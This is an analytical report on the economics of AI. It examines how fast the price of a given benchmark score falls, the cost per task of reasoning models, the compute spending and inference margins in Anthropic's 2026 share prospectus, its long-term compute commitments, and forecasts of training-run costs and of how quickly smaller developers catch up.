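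Part of the difference is that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye put the early rate of decline at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) and the rate two years later at 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). If the rate slows steadily in between, the price of a newly reached score falls about 140-fold in its first 18 months. The science example is still five times steeper than that, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

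Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium. Another likely reason prices fall faster at first is that record-setting models tend to be large and to reason at length, which leaves a lot of computation to cut. Once a small model reaches the same score with a short answer, further savings are harder to find.

The rate also depends on the task. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. Even within mathematics, *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of problems but only a 3.2-fold fall on a harder competition. In an earlier analysis, which used prices per token, Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

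### Chips, software, smaller models and margins

A provider can charge less because its chips are cheaper, its serving software gets more tokens out of each chip, a smaller or distilled model now performs as well, or it accepts a lower profit margin. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate some of these causes in *The Price of Progress*.

The researchers calculated what each model cost to run on a test by multiplying archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens the model used. They then used a regression to predict the logarithm of that cost from the model's score and the date, so the date's coefficient gave the price trend at a constant score. The main version of the regression excludes any model if an earlier model scored higher and cost less.

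Gundlach and colleagues ran the same regression on open-weight models alone. Anyone with chips can sell access to these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, shrinking profit margins are a plausible reason. They also divided out a 30% yearly fall in the price of computing, close to the 28% that Cottier and colleagues assumed for GPT-4's chips. The mathematics test is a practice version of an American school competition.

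| Cause | Science test, yearly fall | Mathematics test, yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better models and software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All causes multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

On a third test, which involves fixing software bugs, the price fell by a factor of 4.7. That estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90% range runs from a 47% rise to a 32-fold fall.

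The competition row has the weakest support. The 90% ranges on the science test overlap heavily, at 2.4- to 11.5-fold for all models and 2.2- to 9.6-fold for open ones, so the data can't establish that margins shrank at all. The threefold row is the remainder after the other adjustments, and it combines the effects of distillation, better training data, new model designs and serving software. It may also include some hardware progress, because newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic per dollar.

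Gundlach and colleagues compare their threefold annual estimate with another study's 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware. But that gain was spread over 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year. The threefold figure also depends on selecting the best-value models. With every open model included, the cost of the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than it should have fallen from cheaper chips alone.

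*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) helps to separate the effect of better models from that of cheaper serving. Zhu collected list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that, from January 2025 to July 2026, the price of an unchanged model fell by 7% a year. That fall can come only from better chips, better serving software or lower margins. The price adjusted for capability fell by about 40% a year, because new models offered more than old ones for similar money.

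Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek's R1, o3-mini and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 entered Zhu's data. Most of these are small versions of larger models, which suggests that smaller models were the most important cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because companies often keep an old product's price unchanged and pass on their savings through the next one. Chip makers did this with processors, as Zhu notes, and it distorted official price statistics.

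In September 2026, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Franzen reports that OpenAI credited better inference and caching. That may well be true, but OpenAI changed the model and the price at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price cut came from a smaller model or a thinner margin.

Zhu's 40% is a fall of only 1.7-fold a year, far less than Epoch AI's 13-fold. Zhu averages over all models on sale, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest. But even in Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest models above a fixed capability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Zhu's main index also measures the price per token rather than per answer. If GPT-5.6 Luna is typical, shorter answers explain a good part of the gap. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one date, and the results did not show whether that price had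 risen or fallen.

### Price per token and cost per task

A company's bill can rise even when the price per token falls. Suppose a company replaces an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model that costs half as much per token. This example ignores input tokens.

| | Old model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 800 | 6,000 |
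| Cost per attempt | 0.8 cents | 3 cents |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per correct answer | 1.6 cents | 3.3 cents |

The last row follows *Cost-of-Pass*, which divides the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. The company pays half as much per token but twice as much per correct answer. The result can reverse on harder questions. If the old model succeeds only 10% of the time, each of its correct answers costs 8 cents, and the reasoning model is cheaper if it succeeds on more than 38% of its attempts.

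This assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that recognising a correct answer costs nothing. If an engineer on $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, the check costs $5 and the token price hardly matters. A more reliable model would then save money even if its tokens cost many times as much.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes the average cost of running a task from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The figures below come from the firm's *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), except for some token prices, which are calculated from the discounts it reports.

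| Model | Price per million tokens, input/output | Cost per task | Score compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | $1.99 | 6 points lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | $3.26 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $1.05 | 5 points lower |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | $0.72 | 1 point lower |

GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only 1.6 times as much per task. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same main prices as GPT-6 Sol and produced 10% to 30% more output tokens, yet it cost 31% less per task. The only price that changed was for cached input, text the model has already processed, which fell from 20 to 10 cents per million tokens. Cached input can make up most of an agent's bill because the agent rereads its context at every step. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have needed fewer steps.

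### What the provider pays

A buyer cannot work out the provider's own cost from the bill. Suppose serving a million tokens costs a company $1. It charges $2.50 at a margin of 60% and $1.25 at a margin of 20%, so cutting the margin halves the price without any technical progress. A company can also charge less than its costs for years if investors cover the losses, and in a price series this would look like AI getting cheaper.

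List prices can also be higher than what customers pay, because large customers negotiate discounts and many providers charge less for work that can wait. Zhu could not observe what customers paid, so the prices they paid may have fallen faster or slower than list prices. One model in the study had three different prices at its release, depending on where a customer bought it.

The number of copies a cluster can run depends on how much chip time each copy uses, so a price cut that comes from a thinner profit margin doesn't increase it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about competition, their 11.7-fold yearly fall in price on the mathematics test corresponds to a fall of about 4.7-fold in the cost of serving. Newer chips account for a factor of 1.4 of that, so a company with a fixed cluster would gain only the remaining factor of 3.3.

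### Models that have seen the questions

A low price for a test score can also mean that the test's questions were in the model's training data. GPQA Diamond has been public since 2023, so a small model could memorise some of the answers and reach 75% without the ability the score is supposed to measure. This would appear in the series as a price cut.

Zhu's capability scale relies on ten tests to link older models to newer ones. Nine had enough data to check whether models from different years with the same estimated ability did equally well. On six of those nine, they did not. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

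Removing the six tests hardly changed the ranking of the models but slowed the estimated fall in prices. By Zhu's main method, the estimate went from 40% to 29% a year, a difference that could be due to chance. By a simpler method, which ignores uncertainty in the capability estimates, it went from 59% to 32%. A price index depends on how far apart the models are in capability as well as on their order. Without the six tests, buyers seemed to pay about half as much for the same gain in capability, so each new model counted as a smaller price cut.

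This is a reason to put more trust in price declines measured on private tests, and to expect smaller savings on a company's own work than on a well-known exam. It doesn't show that the 725-fold example is wrong, since Zhu measured something different.

### The same score for less, the best score for more

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported that GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task, or about 49 cents if Astra still cost $3.26. OpenAI had released Astra only in September. Most of the saving comes from Sol's price per token, which is a fifth of Astra's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also says the new models get better results with fewer output tokens.

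GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6.1 Sol's overall score at 15% of the price, but it performed worse on some tasks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on its separate index for coding agents, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about software. Buyers who need those facts therefore got worse performance for the lower price.

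Meanwhile, the best available result has tended to get more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as token prices generally fell. Their data include only five to seven record-setting models per test, so the range is rough. They also found that about half of the best-value models' progress on the science test disappeared when they held the cost of running the test constant. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case, costing about $3,000 a task at its highest setting on a set of abstract puzzles.

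The rise has exceptions, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and costs 20% less per token. But reasoning models often do better the longer they run, as *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains, so a buyer who wants the best result can usually pay for a longer run.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this shift toward longer reasoning creates a lasting economic burden, because users pay for inference each time they use a model, while a developer can spread the cost of training across all users. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls so quickly.

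The price of a fixed level of performance can fall while the price of the best performance rises, so the change in a buyer's bill depends on which of the two they want. Suppose the best model costs $10 a task this year. At Epoch AI's average rate, the same performance will cost about 80 cents next year, so a buyer whose task stays the same will pay less. But if the cost of the best result rises 3- to 18-fold in a year, next year's best model will cost $30 to $180 a task. A company that always buys the previous year's best performance would then pay about 80 cents a task next year and $2.30 to $14 the year after. Its bill would be a thirteenth of what buyers of the best model paid a year earlier, but would still grow 3- to 18-fold, as theirs did.

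## Anthropic's share prospectus: training and inference in company accounts

Customers' bills don't show what a provider spends to serve them. But a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish its accounts, and Anthropic published its own in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, which would raise about $79 billion for the company before fees.

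The accounts show what Anthropic spends on computing in total. Working out its profit on inference also requires knowing how much of that computing serves customers, which is much harder to establish.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra, an investment research company, reports that Anthropic spent another $9.863 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) gives a 64% rise in compute costs for the second quarter, which the table uses to split the first half into quarters. The figures for early 2025 come from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the filing.

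| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue ÷ compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | 0.40 | – |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | $0.6 billion loss |

A ratio of 2.08 means compute took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, and 1.72 means it took 58 cents. The ratio rises when a company serves tokens more efficiently, but also when it raises prices or runs fewer experiments. It also depends heavily on timing. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute costs in any one quarter are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that pays for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. In the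 second quarter, revenue grew 144% while compute costs grew 64%. In the third, revenue grew 47% and compute costs 77%.

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity and a $5.0 billion bill for short-term compute. Short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than what the company buys under its long contracts, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

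The premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute is not public, but about 50% would be enough to explain the fall in the ratio. At that premium, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts. The quarter's compute bill would have been $8.2 billion and the ratio 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. This assumes that Anthropic used little short-term compute before July. Price cuts explain less of the fall. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and adding that back raises the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online.

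Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104.0 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from notes that turn into shares and similar contracts, and had little to do with the cost of AI. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and under accounting rules it had to record the increase as a loss. Over the same nine months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

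### How profitable is inference?

Neither Sacra nor Nolan splits the compute bill into training, research and serving customers. Sacra warns that because the bill covers more than serving, the ratio doesn't give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic also doesn't disclose how many tokens it served or what each one cost. Outsiders could have used those two numbers to calculate the cost of serving directly.

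Without them, the margin on inference depends on an assumption about the share of compute that serves customers:

Inference margin = 1 − (share serving customers × compute expense ÷ revenue)

| Share of compute serving customers | Margin, second quarter | Margin, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 85% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 100% | 52% | 42% |

The last row is the most informative, because it needs no assumption about the split. Even if customers had used every chip Anthropic paid for, 42% of its third-quarter revenue would have been left after paying for the chips. On average, then, Anthropic was not selling tokens in 2026 for less than the cost of the computing behind them, which some critics have suspected AI developers of doing.

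*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, an article by Palazzolo in the technology publication The Information, gives a much higher margin than any in the quarterly results. The whole compute bill was 45% of revenue in the first half, so the 85% figure cannot be the margin after all computing costs. If it deducts only the cost of the computing that served customers, serving took about 27% of the bill in the first half and development took the other 73%. The split would be different if the margin covered only sales to businesses, for example, or left out the computing used by people who pay nothing.

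Fees to other companies also affect Anthropic's margin. More than 40% of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. If they kept 20% of the price and Anthropic counted the full price as revenue, the fees would take about 8% of its total revenue, lowering an inference margin of 85% to 77%.

Some customers may also cost more to serve than they pay, which an average would not show. Subscriptions brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month regardless of how much of its allowance the subscriber uses. If chip time costs Anthropic 15% of the list price of tokens, it loses money on that plan when a subscriber uses more than $1,333 worth of tokens a month at list price. If chip time costs half the list price, that threshold falls to $400.

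### Why the compute bill is hard to divide

Anthropic can record what each chip does each hour, so it could fairly easily divide busy time between serving and development. Idle time is harder to assign. Suppose customers use 40% of the capacity a company pays for, research and training use 30%, and the rest sits idle. If the company keeps spare chips for peak demand, the idle time is a cost of serving. If the chips arrived early for a planned training run, it is a cost of development. This choice changes Anthropic's third-quarter inference margin a good deal.

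| Who pays for idle chips | Share charged to serving | Inference margin |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40% | 77% |
| Both, in proportion to use | 57% | 67% |
| Customers | 70% | 59% |

The 40% is invented, and outsiders can't replace it with a real number. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic doesn't report how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use.

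Chips that do the same work can also have different prices. At the 50% premium assumed above, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute provided about 41% of the quarter's computing. Suppose customers used exactly that share. If Anthropic signed the short-term contracts because customers wanted more than it could supply, serving them cost $5.0 billion and the inference margin was 71%. If it signed them to make room for a training run, serving cost $3.3 billion and the margin was 80%. But the company could have avoided the contracts by cutting back on either activity, so attributing them to just one would be arbitrary.

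Engineers and accountants also classify compute differently. When a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning, the chips are running inference, but the purpose is training. The same is true when a large model writes training text for a small one. A company that sorted its compute by type of calculation would group this work with answering customers, while one that sorted by purpose would count it as development. The claim that "most compute now goes to inference" could therefore be true of a company that uses most of its compute to build new models.

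Anthropic's staff use Claude too. Sacra mentions a team of 15 people who design chips with its help, and an experiment in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours to search biological data. At the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5, those tokens would be worth at most $4,200. If chip time costs 15% of the list price, the company's own cost was about $630. These sums are tiny, but the same question of how to value tokens arises whenever an engineer uses Claude to help build the next Claude. Charging staff the list price instead of the cost of chip time would make that part of development look more than six times as expensive.

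Strauss and O'Reilly want American regulators to require AI companies to publish token volumes, along with revenue and cost per token. They compare this with the rules that require oil producers to report their output and average production cost per barrel. These disclosures would be a large improvement on a single compute figure. But cost per token would leave out training, just as the production cost of a barrel leaves out exploration. Companies would also need a common rule for idle chips. Even then, averages could mislead, because rereading a token from a cache costs far less than writing a new one. A company whose customers mostly run long agent sessions, which reread many cached tokens, would appear very efficient.

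### Experiments, final runs and OpenAI's accounts

Even with a reliable figure for serving, readers could not work out what a Claude model cost to train, because final training runs take only a minority of research compute. Denain and Wu found shares ranging from 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 to 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute that year, so final runs cost about $480 million, and the remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments and other research.

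Applying the lowest and highest of those shares to Anthropic's third quarter gives a wide range.

| Share of compute serving customers | Left for development | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $7.4 billion | $0.7–1.7 billion |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | $0.5–1.1 billion |
| 75% | $2.5 billion | $0.2–0.6 billion |

Even an estimate based on Anthropic's own quarterly results could put its spending on final runs in three months anywhere from about $240 million to $1.7 billion. The range might be wider, because MiniMax is much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI's share is two years old. An even split between serving and development seems a reasonable middle assumption, since Epoch AI's research suggested it was best for a developer, but the quarterly figures don't confirm that Anthropic follows it.

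Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, against $1.03 for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic spent about $2.80 for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, so OpenAI's ratio was not unusual for a leading developer at the time.

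OpenAI's accounts include a line for "cost of revenue", meaning the cost of delivering what the company sold. About 81% of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, as did close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. If all of that roughly $17 billion belonged to cost of revenue, the line would have come to about $21 billion, far more than OpenAI's revenue. Part of the money was therefore probably for research, and OpenAI must have divided Microsoft's bills between delivering its products and developing new ones. The reported margin depends on that division. Microsoft also takes a share of OpenAI's revenue, so some of the money didn't buy computing.

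### Renting chips instead of buying them

A developer that buys its chips records the full price as capital spending and then charges it against profit over the chips' life. The invented company from the first section would record $1.5 billion for its cluster, then $300 million a year in depreciation for five years. If it rented the same chips from a cloud company at $4 an hour each, it would record no capital spending and an expense of about $840 million a year. Under American accounting rules, its promise to pay $4.2 billion over five years for that service wouldn't appear on the balance sheet as a debt.

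Anthropic has mostly rented its computing capacity. Until recently, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, it bought computing services from companies such as Amazon and Google and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. Its capital spending therefore excluded almost everything it spent on chips.

Anthropic is now leasing more of its equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases through the chip company Broadcom for systems built on Google's chips. Accounting rules treat such leases more like purchases. Once the supplier hands over the equipment, the company leasing it records an asset and a matching debt on its balance sheet. Signed leases that haven't started stay off the balance sheet, so a growing company can owe far more than its balance sheet shows.

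The move from services to leases can also change reported profit without changing what the company pays. If a lease counts as a financed purchase, part of each payment is interest, which companies report separately from operating profit. With equal yearly payments and an assumed interest rate of 6%, about $25 billion of the $161 billion would be interest. Operating profit over the five years would be that much higher than if Anthropic had paid the same sums for a cloud service. Its 2026 margins may therefore not be directly comparable with those of later years.

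Another contract became public through the accounts of the supplier, SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for compute, or $15 billion a year. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* adds that SpaceX built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt and could recover its investment in under a month. That figure almost certainly covers only the buildings and their power and cooling, because Epoch AI puts computing hardware alone at about $30 million per megawatt, 11 times as much. At $2.7 million per megawatt, one month's rent would pay for about 460 megawatts. With hardware included, the same capacity would cost about $15 billion, which would take a year of rent to recover before any operating costs. That is still a very fast return, and it suggests why Anthropic would prefer long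 contracts at lower prices.

### $800 billion or $895 billion?

Reports of Anthropic's future commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they cover different periods and contracts.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $69.8 billion | payments due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 |
| $121.3 billion | Google's cloud service |
| $161 billion | five-year equipment leases through Broadcom |
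| $447.5 billion | all commitments due before 2031 |
| about $800 billion | contracts listed in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | all commitments in the November amendment |

The October filing left the total blank, so Parekh's $800 billion appears to be the sum of the amounts listed for each supplier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the same rough total and expects the company to need more. Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion includes short-term commitments, leases that haven't started and contracts signed after the end of September. The commitment to Google's cloud rose by $6.8 billion between the two filings, which explains only a small part of the difference.

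The headline of *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a figure of $441 billion. This is close to the $447.5 billion due before 2031 and may be an earlier version of the same figure. Nearly all of the remaining $448 billion is due between 2031 and 2045.

These totals cover computing capacity that Anthropic can use for either training or serving customers, a choice it can make when the chips arrive, so they are not training budgets. If demand is lower than expected, idle serving chips can run experiments, but experiments don't bring in revenue to cover the payments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these fixed payments with customers' freedom to leave at any time. At the end of September, contracts with customers guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of what it has to pay suppliers over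 the following year.

If Anthropic records $69.8 billion of compute expense over the year, it needs revenue of about $120 billion to keep its ratio of revenue to compute expense at 1.72, or $145 billion to return it to 2.08. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, so the required growth is modest by the company's recent standards. The revenue needed is a rough estimate, because any further short-term compute would add to the expense and a lease payment doesn't always become an expense in the same year.

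## Forecasts of who can afford a frontier model

Anthropic's commitments show what one company expects to pay to stay at the frontier. Most earlier forecasts covered only the price of a single training run or cluster, and their accuracy depends on which of the two the forecaster meant.

### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues based their 2024 prediction of a billion-dollar training run on their $40 million estimate for GPT-4 and the 2.4-fold yearly growth in costs. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a cost of about $1.1 billion by January 2027. Their error range for the growth rate, 2.0- to 2.9-fold, gives $560 million to $2.3 billion. They concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to afford frontier models.

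At the central rate, the most expensive run should have cost about $740 million by July 2026. Poleg's series had reached roughly $400 million by then, so costs had grown only about twofold a year. If they continue at that rate, the first billion-dollar run will come in late 2027. The gap between the forecast and the series is small, given that a single amortised estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or four. The series also covers only some models, so a more expensive run may already have happened.

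Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected much faster growth. The venture capital firm a16z published one of his forecasts in 2023. The Decoder, the data centre news site DCD and Tom's Hardware (in *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*) reported three more from 2024 interviews.

| Published by | Forecast | What the price is for |
|---|---|---|
| a16z | about $1 billion in 2024, several billion or even $10 billion in 2025 | a model |
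| The Decoder | close to $1 billion for models then in training, $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | training a model |
| Tom's Hardware | about $1 billion for models then in training, $10 billion or $100 billion between 2025 and 2027 | training a model |
| DCD | a few billion in 2025, over $10 billion in 2026, $100 billion by 2027 | models at first, then clusters |

The larger figures were far too high as forecasts of what a single training run would cost. Ten billion dollars is 25 times the estimated cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026. The figures look more accurate as forecasts of what a cluster would cost, since a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion.

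The forecasts were too low if read as estimates of all the computing a company uses. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which would cost about $72 billion to build at that price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would cost each company roughly $190–230 billion. Amodei was right that leading developers would need computing on this scale, but they have not put most of it into single training runs.

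### Frontier models under 10²⁶ FLOP

The best evidence on recent training runs comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, the count includes reinforcement learning.

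Training GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP. On the hypothetical cluster from the first section, the full 10²⁶ FLOP would take 37 million chip-hours, which would cost about $150 million to rent or $53 million as a share of the purchase price. The cost could be considerably higher for a model with a long final stage of reinforcement learning, which leaves chips idle more often than pretraining does.

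Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, made one of the estimates that proved too high. He had guessed that training some of Anthropic's Opus models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In reply to backslashN, he lowered his guess for the parameters used per token from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for the training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total falls to 7 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of his first estimate. Both sets of guesses would have seemed reasonable a week earlier.

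Kaplan's explanation is that better methods have contributed more than extra compute to recent growth in capabilities. Some of his examples concern reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure prediction on different datasets and the index combines tests run under different conditions, so small differences mean little.

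Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so some runs may have been larger. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He also suspects that one Opus model was trained partly using Mythos. If so, the compute total for this smaller model may leave out most of the compute needed to produce it from scratch, as with the Apertus students.

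Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending that much every four days.

| What the money pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | $150 million |
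| The most expensive run up to July 2026, amortised | $400 million |
| Anthropic's compute for three months in 2026 | $9.9 billion |
| OpenAI's planned compute for 2026 | $50 billion |

The run in the first row would cost less than a day and a half of Anthropic's budget. If the price of the largest run doubles each year while a company's compute spending quadruples, the run's share of that spending falls to an eighth of what it was in three years. The rest of the spending pays for experiments, other models and serving customers. A company can therefore train a frontier model fairly cheaply and still need tens of billions of dollars a year to develop the next one and sell the current one.

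### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs don't necessarily let smaller companies catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a model in two steps. Money buys compute at a rate that depends on chip prices, and compute produces performance at a rate that depends on training methods:

Performance = f(compute), where compute = h(money spent)

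As both functions improve, the same performance costs less each year, which the paper calls the access effect, and the same money buys better performance, which it calls the performance effect. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford to train such a model, but a laboratory with $1,000 could train a much better one.

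Suppose three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and a new ability appears above a certain level of performance. The richest developer reaches that level first. The second can afford it a few years later, and eventually so can the third, but by then the richest has improved further, so the three stay in the same order.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Epoch AI says that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates give a gain of about 7.8-fold per dollar a year. The worked example in the table starts from a $400 million run and measures what money buys in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips.

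| Years from now | Cost of matching today's run | Effective compute from $400 million | Effective compute if the leader doubles its spending yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $51 million | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | $6.6 million | 61 | 240 |
| 3 | $0.8 million | 470 | 3,800 |

The second column shows the access effect and the third shows the performance effect. The last column more closely matches what leading developers do, because they have increased their spending along with their efficiency.

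A newcomer should not expect to do a training run for $800,000, a price that sounds affordable for a university department, because leading developers keep many of their best methods private. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. A newcomer has to rediscover such methods, hire people who know them or wait for a leak. Some of the gain may also come from training on text written by larger models, and a newcomer has to buy that text or do without it.

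Chip prices may not bring the cost down either, since rental prices rose in 2026. The example also covers only the final training run. The table below adds less favourable assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of matching today's run in three years |
|---|---|
| Sixfold gains from methods, 30% from chips | $0.8 million |
| The compute needed halves only every nine months, as it did in image recognition | $11 million |
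| A dollar also buys no more computing than today | $25 million |
| Experiments and failed runs also raise compute spending to 4–10 times the final run | $100–250 million |

Staff and data would cost extra. The figure in the last row may be too pessimistic for a company that can copy published designs, but it is at least 100 times the figure in the first. A company that spent this money would own a model three years out of date. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, as they have on Epoch AI's tests, customers could buy the same performance after those three years for about a two-thousandth of its original price.

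The model also predicts how long a poorer rival stays behind. If both spend a constant amount:

Years to reach the leader's current level = log(leader's budget ÷ rival's budget) ÷ log(yearly gain per dollar)

With a 7.8-fold annual gain, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget needs 13 months to catch up, and one with a hundredth needs 27. Voronoi, a data graphics site, shows Anthropic spending $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and the Chinese company Z.ai spending $0.18 billion, 23 times less. The Anthropic figure comes from reported projections for 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate of gain, Z.ai should be about 18 months behind. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matches closed models from only six or seven months earlier on an index of cyber capabilities.

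The comparison is rough because Z.ai has probably raised its spending since then, but the formula seems to overstate the lag. It assumes that developers learn nothing from one another, whereas in practice followers can reuse a leader's published research, weights and outputs.

### Leading

Keeping up with Anthropic and OpenAI takes tens of billions of dollars of compute a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025.

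| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Google |
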